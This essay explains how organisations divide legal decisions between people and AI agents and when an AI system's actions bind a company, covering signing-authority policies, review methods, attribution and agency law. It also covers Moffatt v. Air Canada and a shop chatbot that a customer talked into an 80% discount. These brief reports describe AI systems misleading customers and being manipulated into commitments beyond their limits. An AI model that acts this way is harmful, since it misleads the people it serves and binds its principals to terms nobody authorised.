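# Dividing legal decisions between lawyers and AI systems, and deciding what an AI may commit an organisation to

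## What is being divided, and the two ways to get it wrong

Organisations make legal decisions all day, mostly without thinking of them as legal. A legal decision is a choice that determines or changes an organisation's legal position, such as accepting a clause, settling a claim or refusing a customer's request. Lawyers make some of these decisions, but buyers, sales managers and customer-service staff make many more, within rules that lawyers wrote. Companies now also give part of this work to AI agents, which are software that runs on an AI model and carries out several steps with tools such as email or a purchasing system. (In law, "agent" has a different meaning: someone with power to act for another.) Some of those steps create commitments, which are acts or statements that others can legally hold the organisation to, whether or not anyone meant them to bind. Someone therefore has to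 choose which legal decisions a person still reviews and which commitments an AI system may make alone.

### Four levels of delegation

Suppose a furniture maker wants warehouse software that costs $40,000 a year, and the supplier sends its standard contract. One clause caps the supplier's liability at three months' fees. Another sets a three-year term that renews for another three years unless the customer gives notice ninety days before the end.

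An AI system can prepare material on this contract by pulling out the two clauses, summarising the rest and comparing the cap with last year's. It can recommend a course of action, such as asking for a cap of twelve months' fees. It can decide that a cap of three months' fees is tolerable and record that as the company's position. It can also commit the company by sending the supplier an acceptance or clicking the button that concludes the contract.

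While the system only prepares or recommends, someone at the company still has to choose. A bad summary may mislead her or a confident recommendation may sway her, but nothing happens until she acts. Once the system decides, no person has chosen the three-month cap, but a colleague who notices that afternoon can still reverse the decision freely because the supplier hasn't been told. Once the system commits the company, the supplier can hold the company to three years of fees, $120,000 in all, and the company needs the supplier's consent or a legal ground to get out.

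Agents often decide and commit in a single step. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the example of an agent that responds to customer complaints and issues refunds by itself. The firm distinguishes agents from AI that only produces content by this ability to act, which can extend to binding a user to a deal. Deciding and committing can also happen separately. If a system in charge of renewal dates lets the ninety-day deadline pass, the furniture maker owes another $120,000 even though nobody sent anything. A chatbot that misdescribes a returns policy may commit the company to terms that no person or system decided on. An article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny advises managers to define where the AI's recommendation ends and the binding decision begins, and who must confirm that decision, before they let an agent deal with anyone.

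Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its own five levels to a ten-step scale by Sheridan and Verplank, which runs from a human making and implementing every decision to a computer acting alone without having to inform anyone. The four levels used here are coarser and depend on two legal facts: who made the choice and whether an outsider can now rely on it.

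Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a weak one can run alone on a narrow, simple task. Using a better model therefore does not by itself raise a task's level of autonomy. Good test results on contract review give a legal department a reason to consider letting a system accept contracts, but they don't show how much damage a wrong acceptance would do, which depends on the contract.

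### How a company acts through people

A company exists in law but cannot read or sign a contract, so people do both on its behalf. Their authority usually starts with the board of directors, which oversees the business for its owners. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, and gives them power to run the company day to day. The officers pass parts of that power to managers. The delegation of authority is the internal document that records who may approve or sign what, and up to which value. The stated purpose of the *Sample Signature Authorization and Delegation of Authority Policy*, a company template from the National Association of College and University Attorneys, is to ensure that nobody can commit the company without properly delegated authority to sign. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Contract Review and Approval and Signatory Authority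 Policy*, another template, sets its thresholds by the type, duration and amount of the agreement.

Universities tend to publish their versions, which work much as a company's do. UNT System is a group of public universities in Texas. In an archived copy of its *Delegated Authority*, the governing board lets the chancellor approve and sign system contracts below $1 million, and lets each institution's president approve and sign that institution's contracts up to $500,000. Only the chancellor and the presidents may decide who else can exercise part of their power. Mount Holyoke's *Policy and Procedure Regarding Contract Approval, Signatory Authority and Spending Limits* requires one of three named officers to approve any contract over $1 million, and facilities and technology projects above that value also need a vote of the trustees. An officer there may approve a contract and leave someone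 else to sign it, so the college already allows one person to make the decision and another to commit the college to it.

Who must approve a contract also depends on how the organisation measures its value. Willamette University's *Delegation of Signature Authority Policy* counts all payments over the life of the agreement. By that method the warehouse software is a $120,000 contract, and it goes to the president or the head of finance. A manager who looked only at the annual fee would place it two levels lower, below the $50,000 at which Willamette starts to require two signatures.

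The templates and policies have no obvious place for software. They grant authority to individuals and offices, and rely on sanctions that only work on people. For example, under Dartmouth's *Signature Authority Policy*, employees who sign without authority may be personally liable and may lose their jobs. A company that wants an AI agent to accept contracts has to write a separate set of limits for it, called a mandate. It also has to account for outsiders who have never seen its internal rules, since the law sometimes lets them rely on apparent authority.

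### The legal team and its playbook

An in-house legal team consists of lawyers and support staff who work for the organisation under a general counsel or chief legal officer. In the Association of Corporate Counsel's *The Changing C-Suite* (2026), a survey of 1,049 chief legal officers in 43 countries, 84% reported directly to the chief executive. The team reviews and drafts contracts, advises the business, manages disputes and hires outside law firms. It seldom decides what the organisation buys. If a buyer wants warehouse software, for example, a lawyer tells him whether the terms are acceptable, and someone with authority to sign the contract does so.

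Many teams write a playbook, a list of preferred, acceptable and unacceptable contract terms, to avoid giving the same answer hundreds of times. The furniture maker's playbook might list a liability cap of twelve months' fees as preferred, six months' as acceptable and anything lower as unacceptable. The lawyer who writes that rule decides the point for every later contract, and a buyer, a trainee or an AI system can then apply the rule. When a contract contains a clause the playbook does not cover, somebody has to use judgement again.

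Writing a playbook that lawyers trust takes longer than buyers of these tools expect. Legal 500's *What Legal Leaders Are Learning About Making AI Work* (2026) describes in-house lawyers at a breakfast meeting of the legal-services company Axiom who had found generic contract-review tools unreliable without their company's own playbooks and standards. Mondaq's *How The Top Seven Percent Of Legal Teams Prove AI ROI* reports that lawyers at Weatherford, an oilfield-services company, bought a contract-review tool and spent two difficult months building bespoke playbooks. After six months, they needed one hire to handle the volume that had once required two. Axiom sells help with this work, so the success stories call for some caution, though the two difficult months are easier to believe.

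### What AI agents do in this work now

By 2026, AI products cover most of the routine steps in handling a contract. *Tasks to Teammates* (Williams, 2026) lists agents that take a first pass at a contract, apply a playbook, handle incoming requests and send exceptions to a lawyer. Williams works for LegalOn, which sells such software. *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal* (Warren, 2026) describes systems that research a regulation, draft a document from the findings, look for pitfalls and revise the draft, pausing for a person only where the user wants. The article in Hospodářské noviny goes further, describing firms that use AI in purchasing, supplier negotiations and contract approval. Large technology companies have also entered the market. *A General Counsel's guide to AI in the legal function* (McQuillen and Potter, 2026) cites a legal version of Anthropic's Claude,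 Amazon's Quick for Legal and a legal agent in Microsoft's Copilot.

Estimates of how many legal teams use AI depend heavily on the question asked. FTI Consulting and Relativity's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026) reports that 87% of general counsel have teams using generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. In January, the Association of Corporate Counsel found that only 36% of departments were actively deploying generative AI. By late September, another of its surveys found that 85% were deploying AI of some kind, as Law360's *What In-House Candidates Want To Know About Cos.' AI Plans* reports. The tasks are more informative than the totals, and most of the use is for preparation. Among the general counsel FTI Consulting and Relativity surveyed, 83% used or were trying AI for summaries and 63% for finding clauses, but only 37% for first-pass review.

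Agents are much rarer. In *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*, Furman reports on a Thomson Reuters survey of more than 1,500 professional-services organisations, of which 15% already use agents and nearly a third have no plans to. Warren adds that about half of the legal respondents are planning or considering it, and that the need for monitoring and oversight was the second most common reason for hesitation, after a general fear of the unknown. Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026) reports that more than six in ten company litigation teams deploy customised "generative and agentic" tools, but that category includes chatbots as well as agents, so the figure is weak evidence about agents.

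### Prior approval, sampling and escalation

A company that lets a system past the stage of recommending has three basic ways to keep a person involved.

Prior approval is human review before an action takes effect. The agent drafts the acceptance, and a lawyer or manager releases it. This is the only one of the three that can stop a bad commitment on every contract, but a person has to spend time reviewing each one. Feng and colleagues call the user in this role an "approver", who signs off consequential actions and otherwise leaves the agent alone.

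In sampling, a person reviews a selection of actions after they have taken effect. A lawyer might read thirty of last month's six hundred acceptances. She would need the other side's help to undo any she dislikes, but she can see that the agent keeps misreading renewal clauses and correct the problem before next month. Sampling suits small, numerous commitments, where the organisation can tolerate a single mistake but not a repeated one.

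Escalation passes a matter from the system to a person, or from a junior person to a senior one, when a stated trigger is met, such as a value above the limit or a clause outside the playbook. It concentrates human attention where it seems most useful. Its weakness, compared with prior approval of everything, is that somebody must specify the trigger and the system must recognise it. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent may not reliably determine which actions are consequential. If it misses one, the contract goes through without anyone being alerted.

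### The two errors

Over-review means that people check more than the risk justifies. In a legal-operations association's 2026 survey, discussed in Above the Law's *Corporate Legal Departments Are Done Subsidizing Biglaw's Business Model* (2026), 53% of departments named contracts as a growing strain. In-house lawyers spend an average of three hours on a master service agreement, the umbrella contract that governs later orders, according to figures Williams cites. Forty of those a week would occupy three full-time lawyers. Requests pile up, projects start late, and some deals are presumably lost, though customers who go elsewhere seldom give legal delays as the reason. Tired reviewers also begin to approve without reading, which Feng and colleagues call "rubber stamping".

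Under-review means that people check too little, so the organisation takes on obligations that nobody intended. A company that tries to reduce one error tends to increase the other.

Suppose the furniture maker has a three-week backlog, and the head of legal clears it by letting the agent accept any contract that costs less than $50,000 a year. The agent accepts the warehouse software at $40,000 a year, including the three-month liability cap. A year later the software fails for a week and the company loses $300,000 in orders. Even if the supplier was at fault, the cap limits the company's claim to $10,000.

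The head of legal then reverses course and requires a lawyer to approve every acceptance. The agent produces 120 a day. One lawyer working seven and a half hours has less than four minutes for each, so either the queue returns or she starts approving without proper review. If she does that, the next three-month cap will be accepted as the last one was, but later and under her name. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents in general, one that asks for approval is about as risky as one that does not if the user can release an action with a simple approval.

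Fear of blame probably pushes many teams towards the second mistake, because a lawyer who does not know who will answer for an agent's errors has good reason to ask for one more approval. In a survey of more than 800 legal professionals by Ironclad (2026), a contract-software vendor, 96% agreed that they would use AI more extensively if accountability for errors were clearer.

The trade-off is strict only while the company keeps sorting contracts in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 contracts arrive each month and 20 contain a term the company would refuse. Reviewing every contract above $50,000 might mean 200 reviews and catch 8 of the 20. Lowering the limit to $10,000 might mean 600 reviews and catch 15. Moving the limit either way reduces one error, missed terms or unnecessary reviews, but increases the other. If the company instead sorted by clause, sending a lawyer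 any contract with a liability cap below six months' fees, for example, it might need only 100 reviews and catch 16, which is fewer reviews and more catches than under either value limit. This assumes that the system recognises every such clause and that the lawyer reads every contract she is sent, and either assumption could be wrong.

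## When a system's action binds the organisation

If the furniture maker's AI agent accepts the contract for warehouse software, the supplier will expect its $40,000 a year. The company might object that nobody there read the contract, or that the agent had no permission to accept it. These objections fall under different bodies of law. The first is a matter of attribution, the legal step that treats a system's action as the action of a particular person or organisation. The second is a matter of agency law, which governs people who act for others. The two are easy to confuse because discussions of both use the word "agent", and the confusion matters most when a system breaks a limit that only its owner knew about.

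### Attribution under the UN model law

Businesses have let computers order goods from one another for decades. When a stock program orders more screws, the order is clearly linked to the company because someone there chose the stock level that triggers it. But an AI agent can agree to terms that nobody chose, and legal scholars have asked whether its output still expresses the will of the person who uses it. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, addresses this question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide.

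A model law is a draft for national legislatures to copy. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states in December 2024, but it has force only in states that enact it. It is unclear whether any have. The text it supplements, a 1996 model law on electronic commerce, eventually became law in more than 90 states, so this one may spread too.

Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract on the sole ground that no person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. The same rule covers single actions during a contract, such as a notice of termination or an insurer's rejection of a claim. Every other objection remains available. For instance, if a contract requires a person to confirm each renewal, article 5 does not validate a renewal that the system confirmed by itself. Having a lawyer watch the system gives a company no advantage under this rule, because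 the definition of an automated system covers anything capable of acting without necessary human review, whether or not somebody supervises it.

Article 7 determines whose action a system's action is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. The furniture maker and its timber supplier might agree that an order counts as the furniture maker's only if it carries a code from the purchasing office. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person "who uses the system for that purpose". A surprising result does not by itself prevent attribution.

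It isn't always obvious who "uses" a system. Suppose the furniture maker rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor, which runs the agent on its own servers and updates the model every few weeks. The guide's test is who has the strongest link to the action, judged objectively, and it names five factors that may be relevant:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself
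- who gained from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the established practice between the parties

The furniture maker switched the agent on, gave it a budget and a list of goods, and receives the timber. The timber is for its factory, and it has bought timber this way before. The vendor has some control over how the agent behaves, but every other factor favours attributing the order to the furniture maker. Nobody there knew about the particular order, but the user need not be aware of each operation. If a faulty update caused a bad order, the company may have a claim against the vendor. The model law does not affect that claim, and the timber supplier need not be involved in it.

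The factors would be less conclusive for a marketplace whose own agent picks the seller and sets the price for each buyer. Control would point to the marketplace, while benefit would point to the buyer. The guide does not weight the factors, so a judge would have to decide how much each one counts.

Attribution connects an output to a person rather than to the machine, but other law determines the consequences, including who pays for any loss. UNCITRAL states in the guide that article 7 does not displace agency law, since the person using a system may be using it on someone else's behalf. If a buyer at the furniture maker signs up for a shopping agent on her own initiative and uses it to order varnish for the factory, the order may be attributed only to her. Whether it binds the company then depends on her authority, just as it would if she had ordered by telephone.

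### The American statutes

The United States had rules on this long before the model law. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a common text for states to adopt, and every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act calls a program or other automated means that acts without human review an "electronic agent". An electronic agent is a tool, and the label does not make it an agent under agency law.

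Section 14 corresponds roughly to article 5. In the version on the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* page, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one, as when a customer clicks a button she knows will complete a purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says the act probably allows AI agents to make binding transactions without human review, with a caveat for individuals who had no chance to correct an error.

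Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and whoever relies on the record may prove this in any manner. The section has no list of factors like UNCITRAL's, and it does not mention the "user" of a system. A supplier would typically point to the company's login, its security procedure and the delivery address as evidence.

The matching federal rule, in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, "so long as" the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision does not explain when an action is attributable. New York has its own statute, but Proskauer notes that courts have already treated E-SIGN's substantive terms as part of New York law, so the separate statute makes little practical difference here.

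These statutes remove an obstacle and otherwise leave contract law unchanged. An explanation of UETA published by the Alaska Legislature stresses that the act is not a general contracting statute. E-SIGN likewise preserves rules on the parties' rights and obligations, except requirements that a contract be on paper or signed by hand. A company can therefore still argue that the supplier never made a proper offer or that a term is unlawful, but it is unlikely to succeed by arguing only that a machine clicked "accept".

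### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Agency law starts from a relationship between people. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) takes its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law on the subject, which American courts often follow. Under that definition, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. An agent can bind her principal to outsiders in the following ways.

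Actual authority is power that the principal has given the agent. If the head of purchasing tells a buyer that she may spend up to $10,000 on timber, her order for $6,000 binds the company. Actual authority also includes whatever the agent reasonably understands to be part of the job. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent told to have a document delivered by ten the next morning for at most $100. She may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable. If she spends $150 and had no authority to exceed the limit, she owes the extra $50 herself.

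Apparent authority is power that outsiders may reasonably infer from the principal's own conduct. If a company has paid for a buyer's $40,000 orders all year and then cuts her limit without telling the supplier, her next $40,000 order will probably still bind the company. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* illustrates apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign for new products. Her word alone would not normally be enough; the bar must have done something to support it, such as making her manager. Similarly, an AI system's message that it is authorised to spend $50,000 proves very little unless the company set the system up to send such messages.

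Ratification means accepting an unauthorised act after it happens, either in words or by knowingly keeping its benefits. A company ratifies a buyer's unauthorised timber order if it learns of the order and then saws the timber into table tops. Silence may also count as ratification in some circumstances. A later part of the Stanford Law School series argues that customers have arguably adopted a transaction if they had a chance to review and correct it but let it pass. A business that installs an approval screen and lets staff approve transactions without reading them could face the same argument.

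### The apparent-authority argument, premise by premise

Applied to an AI system, a supplier's argument from apparent authority would run as follows.

1. The company did something visible to the supplier which suggested that the system could place orders of this kind.
2. The supplier believed that the system had this power, and believed it because of what the company did.
3. A reasonable supplier in the same position would have believed it too.
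4. An AI system is the kind of thing that can have authority, real or apparent.
5. The company must therefore honour the order, even if it had privately forbidden the system to place it.

Visible conduct by the company is usually easy to find, because it gave the system an account with the supplier, an address on the company's email domain and a way to pay. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of lecture slides on AI agents, also treats an authenticated account as a possible basis for apparent authority. But a login mainly shows that the system may order something. It is weak evidence of how much the system may order, so the supplier will also want to show a history of similar orders that the company paid for without complaint.

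The supplier's belief is harder to establish when the supplier has also automated its side, because its order-taking program has no beliefs about the furniture maker's internal arrangements. A court could look instead at what the supplier's staff expected when they set the program up. UNCITRAL's drafters considered similar guidance, under which a person's state of mind could be inferred from how a system is designed and the circumstances in which it is used. They left it out because legal requirements vary so much. Judges will have to work out the relevant factors case by case.

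Whether a supplier can reasonably accept an order without checking it depends on the order's details. An order for the usual quantity of the usual timber, delivered to the usual factory, gives the supplier no reason to ask questions, but an order for ten years' supply of oak does. An AI system may also place odd orders more often than a human buyer, and courts may be less willing to excuse suppliers who know this from experience and still accept one without calling to check.

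### Whether software can be an agent at all

Software cannot have authority under the Restatement because an agent must be a person with legal capacity, as *Delegating to Machines* notes. The Restatement's commentary specifically excludes computer programs, which it treats as instruments of the people who use them.

One good reason for the exclusion is that an agent must consent to act under someone's control, which a program does not do. Riedl and Desai add that the law disciplines human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, which, like the sanctions in company signing policies, do not work on software. On this view, the supplier's argument fails as stated, because something that cannot be an agent cannot have an agent's apparent authority.

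This would help the company only if agency were the supplier's only way to establish a contract. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out that courts can deal with these transactions without first deciding whether a machine has intent or legal personhood. If the system is an instrument, its order is the company's order, just as a letter is the act of its sender and not of the printer. UNCITRAL's guide also treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that Air Canada argued in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and that the argument failed.

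A company should therefore be careful about insisting that its system is only a tool, because this can leave it worse off than treating the system as an employee. Agency law gives a principal a defence when an agent exceeds their authority and outsiders had no good reason to think the agent was authorised. A company has no equivalent defence for what its tools do.

The supplier can also base the apparent-authority argument on a person, the head of purchasing. She plainly had, or at least appeared to have, power to set up an ordering system for the company, and the supplier relied on her authority to run it, not on any authority of the software. This version avoids the Restatement's objection but leaves open which orders the supplier could reasonably think she had allowed.

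### A 10,000-dollar limit and a 40,000-dollar order

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing system has an internal limit of $10,000 per order. It misreads a pack size and orders oak for $40,000. The supplier confirms the order and ships the oak, and the company then presents the policy that sets the limit.

Under article 7 of the model law, the policy should make no difference to attribution, because the company used the system to buy timber and it did so. The company could argue that it used the system "for that purpose" only up to $10,000, and the wording leaves a little room for this. But that reading would make attribution depend on documents that suppliers never see. It would also weaken the rule that an unexpected outcome does not defeat attribution, since a company could describe almost any unwelcome order as outside the purpose.

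Under agency law, the system had no actual authority to spend $40,000, even assuming a system can have authority at all. Nobody can reasonably read an express ceiling of $10,000 as implying permission to spend four times as much. The supplier must therefore rely on apparent authority or ratification, which depend on facts about the parties' dealings, including what the supplier could see.

| Situation | Attribution | Agency law, if a court applies it to the system or to the person who runs it |
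|---|---|---|
| The supplier did not know of the limit, and the company had paid for similar orders before | The order is the company's | The order probably binds through apparent authority |
| The supplier did not know of the limit, but every earlier order was below $5,000 | The order is the company's, though it may have a defence of mistake | Doubtful, because the supplier perhaps should have asked |
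| The company had told the supplier about the limit | The order is still the company's unless the parties had agreed a procedure that excludes it; a defence of mistake is more likely | The order does not bind unless the company ratifies it |
| The company learns of the order and uses the oak | The order is the company's | The order binds through ratification |

An internal limit therefore does not normally bind a supplier who neither knew of it nor had reason to suspect it. This result follows directly from attribution, but it follows from agency law only if the company's conduct made the order look authorised. The two approaches differ most when the supplier knew about the limit. Agency law then protects the company from the outset, while attribution still treats the order as the company's. The company must then find another reason not to be bound, such as the model law's optional article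 8 on unexpected actions.

A company that wants its limit to count under both should put it in the contract with the supplier. The contract could require a named person to confirm orders above $10,000 before they take effect. The parties would then have an agreed procedure for attribution, and the supplier would know exactly where the system's authority stops. An email announcing the limit would inform the supplier, but it would not establish an agreed procedure.

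Company law in England and in countries that follow it also lets outsiders who deal with a company in good faith assume that it followed its own internal procedures. This indoor management rule comes from *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), in which a company's constitution let its directors borrow only what a shareholder resolution allowed. The directors borrowed from a bank, and the company later argued that there had been no proper resolution. The court held that the bank could assume there had been one. Australia and Canada have versions of the rule in statute.

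For the oak order, the rule would let a supplier who knew that large orders needed a manager's approval assume that this one had it. The rule does not protect outsiders who know or suspect that something is wrong. It can make up for a missing internal step, but it does not give authority to someone who never appeared to have any. The rule developed around directors and officers, so a court would have to extend it to orders from software. That seems natural where a message merely comes from the purchasing department. It is harder to justify where the message includes a notice that an AI system placed the order without human review, because the supplier can then hardly assume that a manager approved it.

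### Whether existing law is enough

Courts have said little about these questions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted in October 2025 that they had not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI systems. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned an AI shopping agent's access to Amazon's website under federal computer-hacking law, not whether an agent's purchases form contracts. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* describes the March 2026 injunction in that case, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated in August.

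Dazza Greenwood, a fellow at CodeX, Stanford Law School's centre for law and technology, is more optimistic about existing statutes. The school's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* describes his hypothesis that UETA, E-SIGN and similar laws can easily address many of the main problems that AI agents raise. He also proposes a standard interface that would make it simple to attribute an agent's actions to a legal person. This is a hypothesis for research, and the school expressly does not endorse it. Greenwood concentrates on an AI system that transacts with a third party for a known user, which is where attribution works best.

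Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman are less confident. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, runs the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania. Their paper *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* appeared in April 2026. According to the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they expect courts to apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. They do not think the market will solve the problem by itself, and they want the businesses that build these systems to help create the missing legal infrastructure before courts do so through litigation.

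In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack recounts the paper's opening example. A manufacturer uses an AI agent to take on new suppliers. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause requiring the manufacturer to cover third-party claims against a supplier, including those caused by the supplier's own conduct. Over one weekend it completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers, about four a minute. On Monday the staff accept deliveries and pay invoices as usual. By the time anyone notices the clause, McCormack says, the company has already ratified most of the deals, because it took the benefits with notice of the terms, though no human had read them.

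The example's step from notice to ratification is open to dispute. Ratification ordinarily requires knowledge of the important facts, and a warehouse worker who unloads a pallet knows nothing about the clause. A supplier could answer that the terms were in the company's records and that a business which chooses not to look takes the risk. The supplier's argument would be stronger if the company knew that its agent accepted terms unread, and weaker if the agent was supposed to reject such clauses and the staff had no reason to think it had failed.

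A simpler argument leads to the same unpleasant result. If the law attributes the agent's acceptances to the manufacturer, the contracts may have been binding by Saturday, in which case Monday's deliveries make no difference. Existing law can therefore settle who made these contracts, and it does so in the suppliers' favour. It deals badly with the number of them. A human buyer who misread a clause would have signed only a few bad contracts before someone in legal caught the mistake.

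The need for proof is a more convincing reason to want new infrastructure. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) reports that McCormack and Hoffman discussed how hard it may be to show what an agent agreed to, and the prospect of class actions over an error repeated in thousands or millions of transactions. McCormack's association is helping to develop the Legal Context Protocol, an open technical standard that lets agents find the terms of a deal and stores a digital fingerprint of those terms with the payment, so that both sides could establish which text applied in a later dispute. McCormack is clear that the protocol does not fix the AI's mistakes or settle what authority an agent had. In the manufacturer's case, it would have preserved the bad clause without correcting it.

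Blycha and colleagues go further and describe a "legal attribution gap". Current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it its authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person and checks its acts against legal rules as it works. Their concern is most persuasive where agents from several organisations act together and nobody can reconstruct which one caused what. "Gap" seems too strong a word where a single company set up, pays for and benefits from a purchasing system. The factors that identify the system's user are mostly on record, though proving what the supplier had reason to know about the limit would be slow.

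## Commitments made without meaning to contract

The furniture maker set up its purchasing agent to buy things, so it should expect the agent to make purchases. But companies also run systems that nobody thinks of as making deals, such as a chatbot that answers questions about delivery or an assistant that replies to a manager's email. A court may still hold the company liable for a misleading statement from one of these systems, even if no contract required the company to honour it, or may find that a casual reply completed a contract.

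### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known case about a misleading chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to find a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, then applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, but Air Canada refused the request.

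The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that does not depend on the false statement being part of a contract. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. The tribunal found that it did, because it was providing a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own webpage contradicted the chatbot, and an employee had admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words".
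3. Air Canada made the statement negligently. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not explain why customers should trust the webpage more.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

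Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not say why. Taken literally, this would also free the airline from liability for what its employees told customers. The well-known argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions comes partly from Christopher Rivers, who decided the case. He interpreted the airline's position that way and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

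The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been $670.88 by the decision's own figures, but two addition errors each reduced them by $10.

Damages for misrepresentation aim to put people where they would have been if nobody had misled them. They do not normally give people what the false statement promised. The tribunal took the bereavement fare of $380 as the market value of each flight, so Moffatt ended up with roughly what the chatbot had promised. In other cases, damages can differ greatly from the value of what was promised.

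### How much weight the decision carries

A tribunal, not a court, decided *Moffatt*, as Business Law Today notes. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, and its rulings do not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written material alone. Rivers also had to identify the legal basis of the claim, because Moffatt had not named one. It is unclear whether any court has since followed the decision.

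The airline also relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets its conditions of carriage. This was its most promising defence, but it did not produce the relevant part of the tariff, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. He did not decide whether suitable terms could have protected the airline. A company that produces its terms and a reasoned argument might do better.

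Even so, the result does not depend on any new theory about AI. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental development of earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. A court could reach the same result under the ordinary rules on misleading statements.

### The 80 per cent discount

In February 2026, the owner of a small British online shop asked for legal advice on Reddit. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site, the shop's chatbot helped customers navigate the site and could record orders and contact details. One customer persuaded it to offer a 25% discount, then 80%, on about £8,000 worth of goods. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, adds that the customer reportedly spent an hour on this and that the chatbot produced a coupon code. The shop's system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit and put the code in the order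 comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

This account comes entirely from the owner's post. The owner wanted sympathy as well as advice, and may have left out facts that would help the customer's side of the dispute.

*Moffatt* is little help to this customer. Compensation for misrepresentation would cover only what the customer lost by believing the chatbot, which is almost nothing because the owner has returned the deposit. To get the goods at a fifth of their price, the customer would have to show that there was a contract, by arguing that the chatbot had apparent authority to set prices.

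Haggling with a chatbot isn't unreasonable in itself. Fortune (2024) reported that a startup called Nibble had sold a negotiating chatbot to more than 200 sellers of jewellery, furniture and car parts. Nor does an hour's persistence settle whether the shop is bound, since customers wear down human salespeople too, and the shop might well have to honour what a tired salesman agreed to. What the customer learned during that hour matters more. By the owner's account, the conversation started with the chatbot's skill at arithmetic and moved on to percentages off a theoretical order, which suggests the customer knew this was not a normal negotiation.

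The rejected code is stronger evidence. Before paying anything, the customer knew that the shop's ordering system would not accept the price, and bypassed it instead of asking the owner. If the post is accurate, relying on the 80% discount was probably unreasonable, and the rules on mistakes that the other side knew about may also count against the customer. The shop would have a much harder case if the chatbot had offered 25% after two minutes and the code had worked.

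Some companies back down without a court ruling. A 2026 news report, *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*, describes a Toronto dealer that withdrew an offer to buy back a customer's car because a chatbot had supposedly generated it by mistake. The dealer later reinstated the offer. This doesn't show whether the offer was binding, but a company facing an angry customer with a written promise has more to consider than its legal position.

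### How little form a contract needs

Most contracts need no signature or formal document. Some transactions, such as sales of land in England, are exceptions, but even then courts may accept as a signature something the sender hardly noticed.

*Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (2019), heard in the County Court at Manchester, arose from a dispute between neighbours on Lake Windermere over a right of way. In March 2018 their solicitors settled it by phone and email, agreeing that one side would buy the other's small lakeside landing plot for £175,000. The seller, Christine Rees, later refused to complete the sale. English law required a signature by or for each party, and her solicitor's name was on the crucial email only because Microsoft Outlook added a footer to his messages.

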